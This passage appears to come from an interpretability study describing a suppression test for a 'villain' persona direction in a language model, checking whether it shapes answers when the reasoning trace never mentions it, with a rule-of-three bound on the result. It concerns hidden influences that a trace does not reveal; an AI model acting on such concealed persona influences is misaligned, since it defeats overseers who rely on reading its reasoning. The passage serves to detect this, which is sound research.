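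The most informative test is to suppress the persona direction in passages where it is active but the trace doesn't mention the persona, using the same controls as in the steering tests on mentions. If the answers become less villainous, the activation was influencing the model even though the text didn't show it. If suppression changes the answer in none of 300 independent passages, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of similar passages where it would, at that layer and strength. The villain could still be represented along another direction, or be active without affecting the answer.
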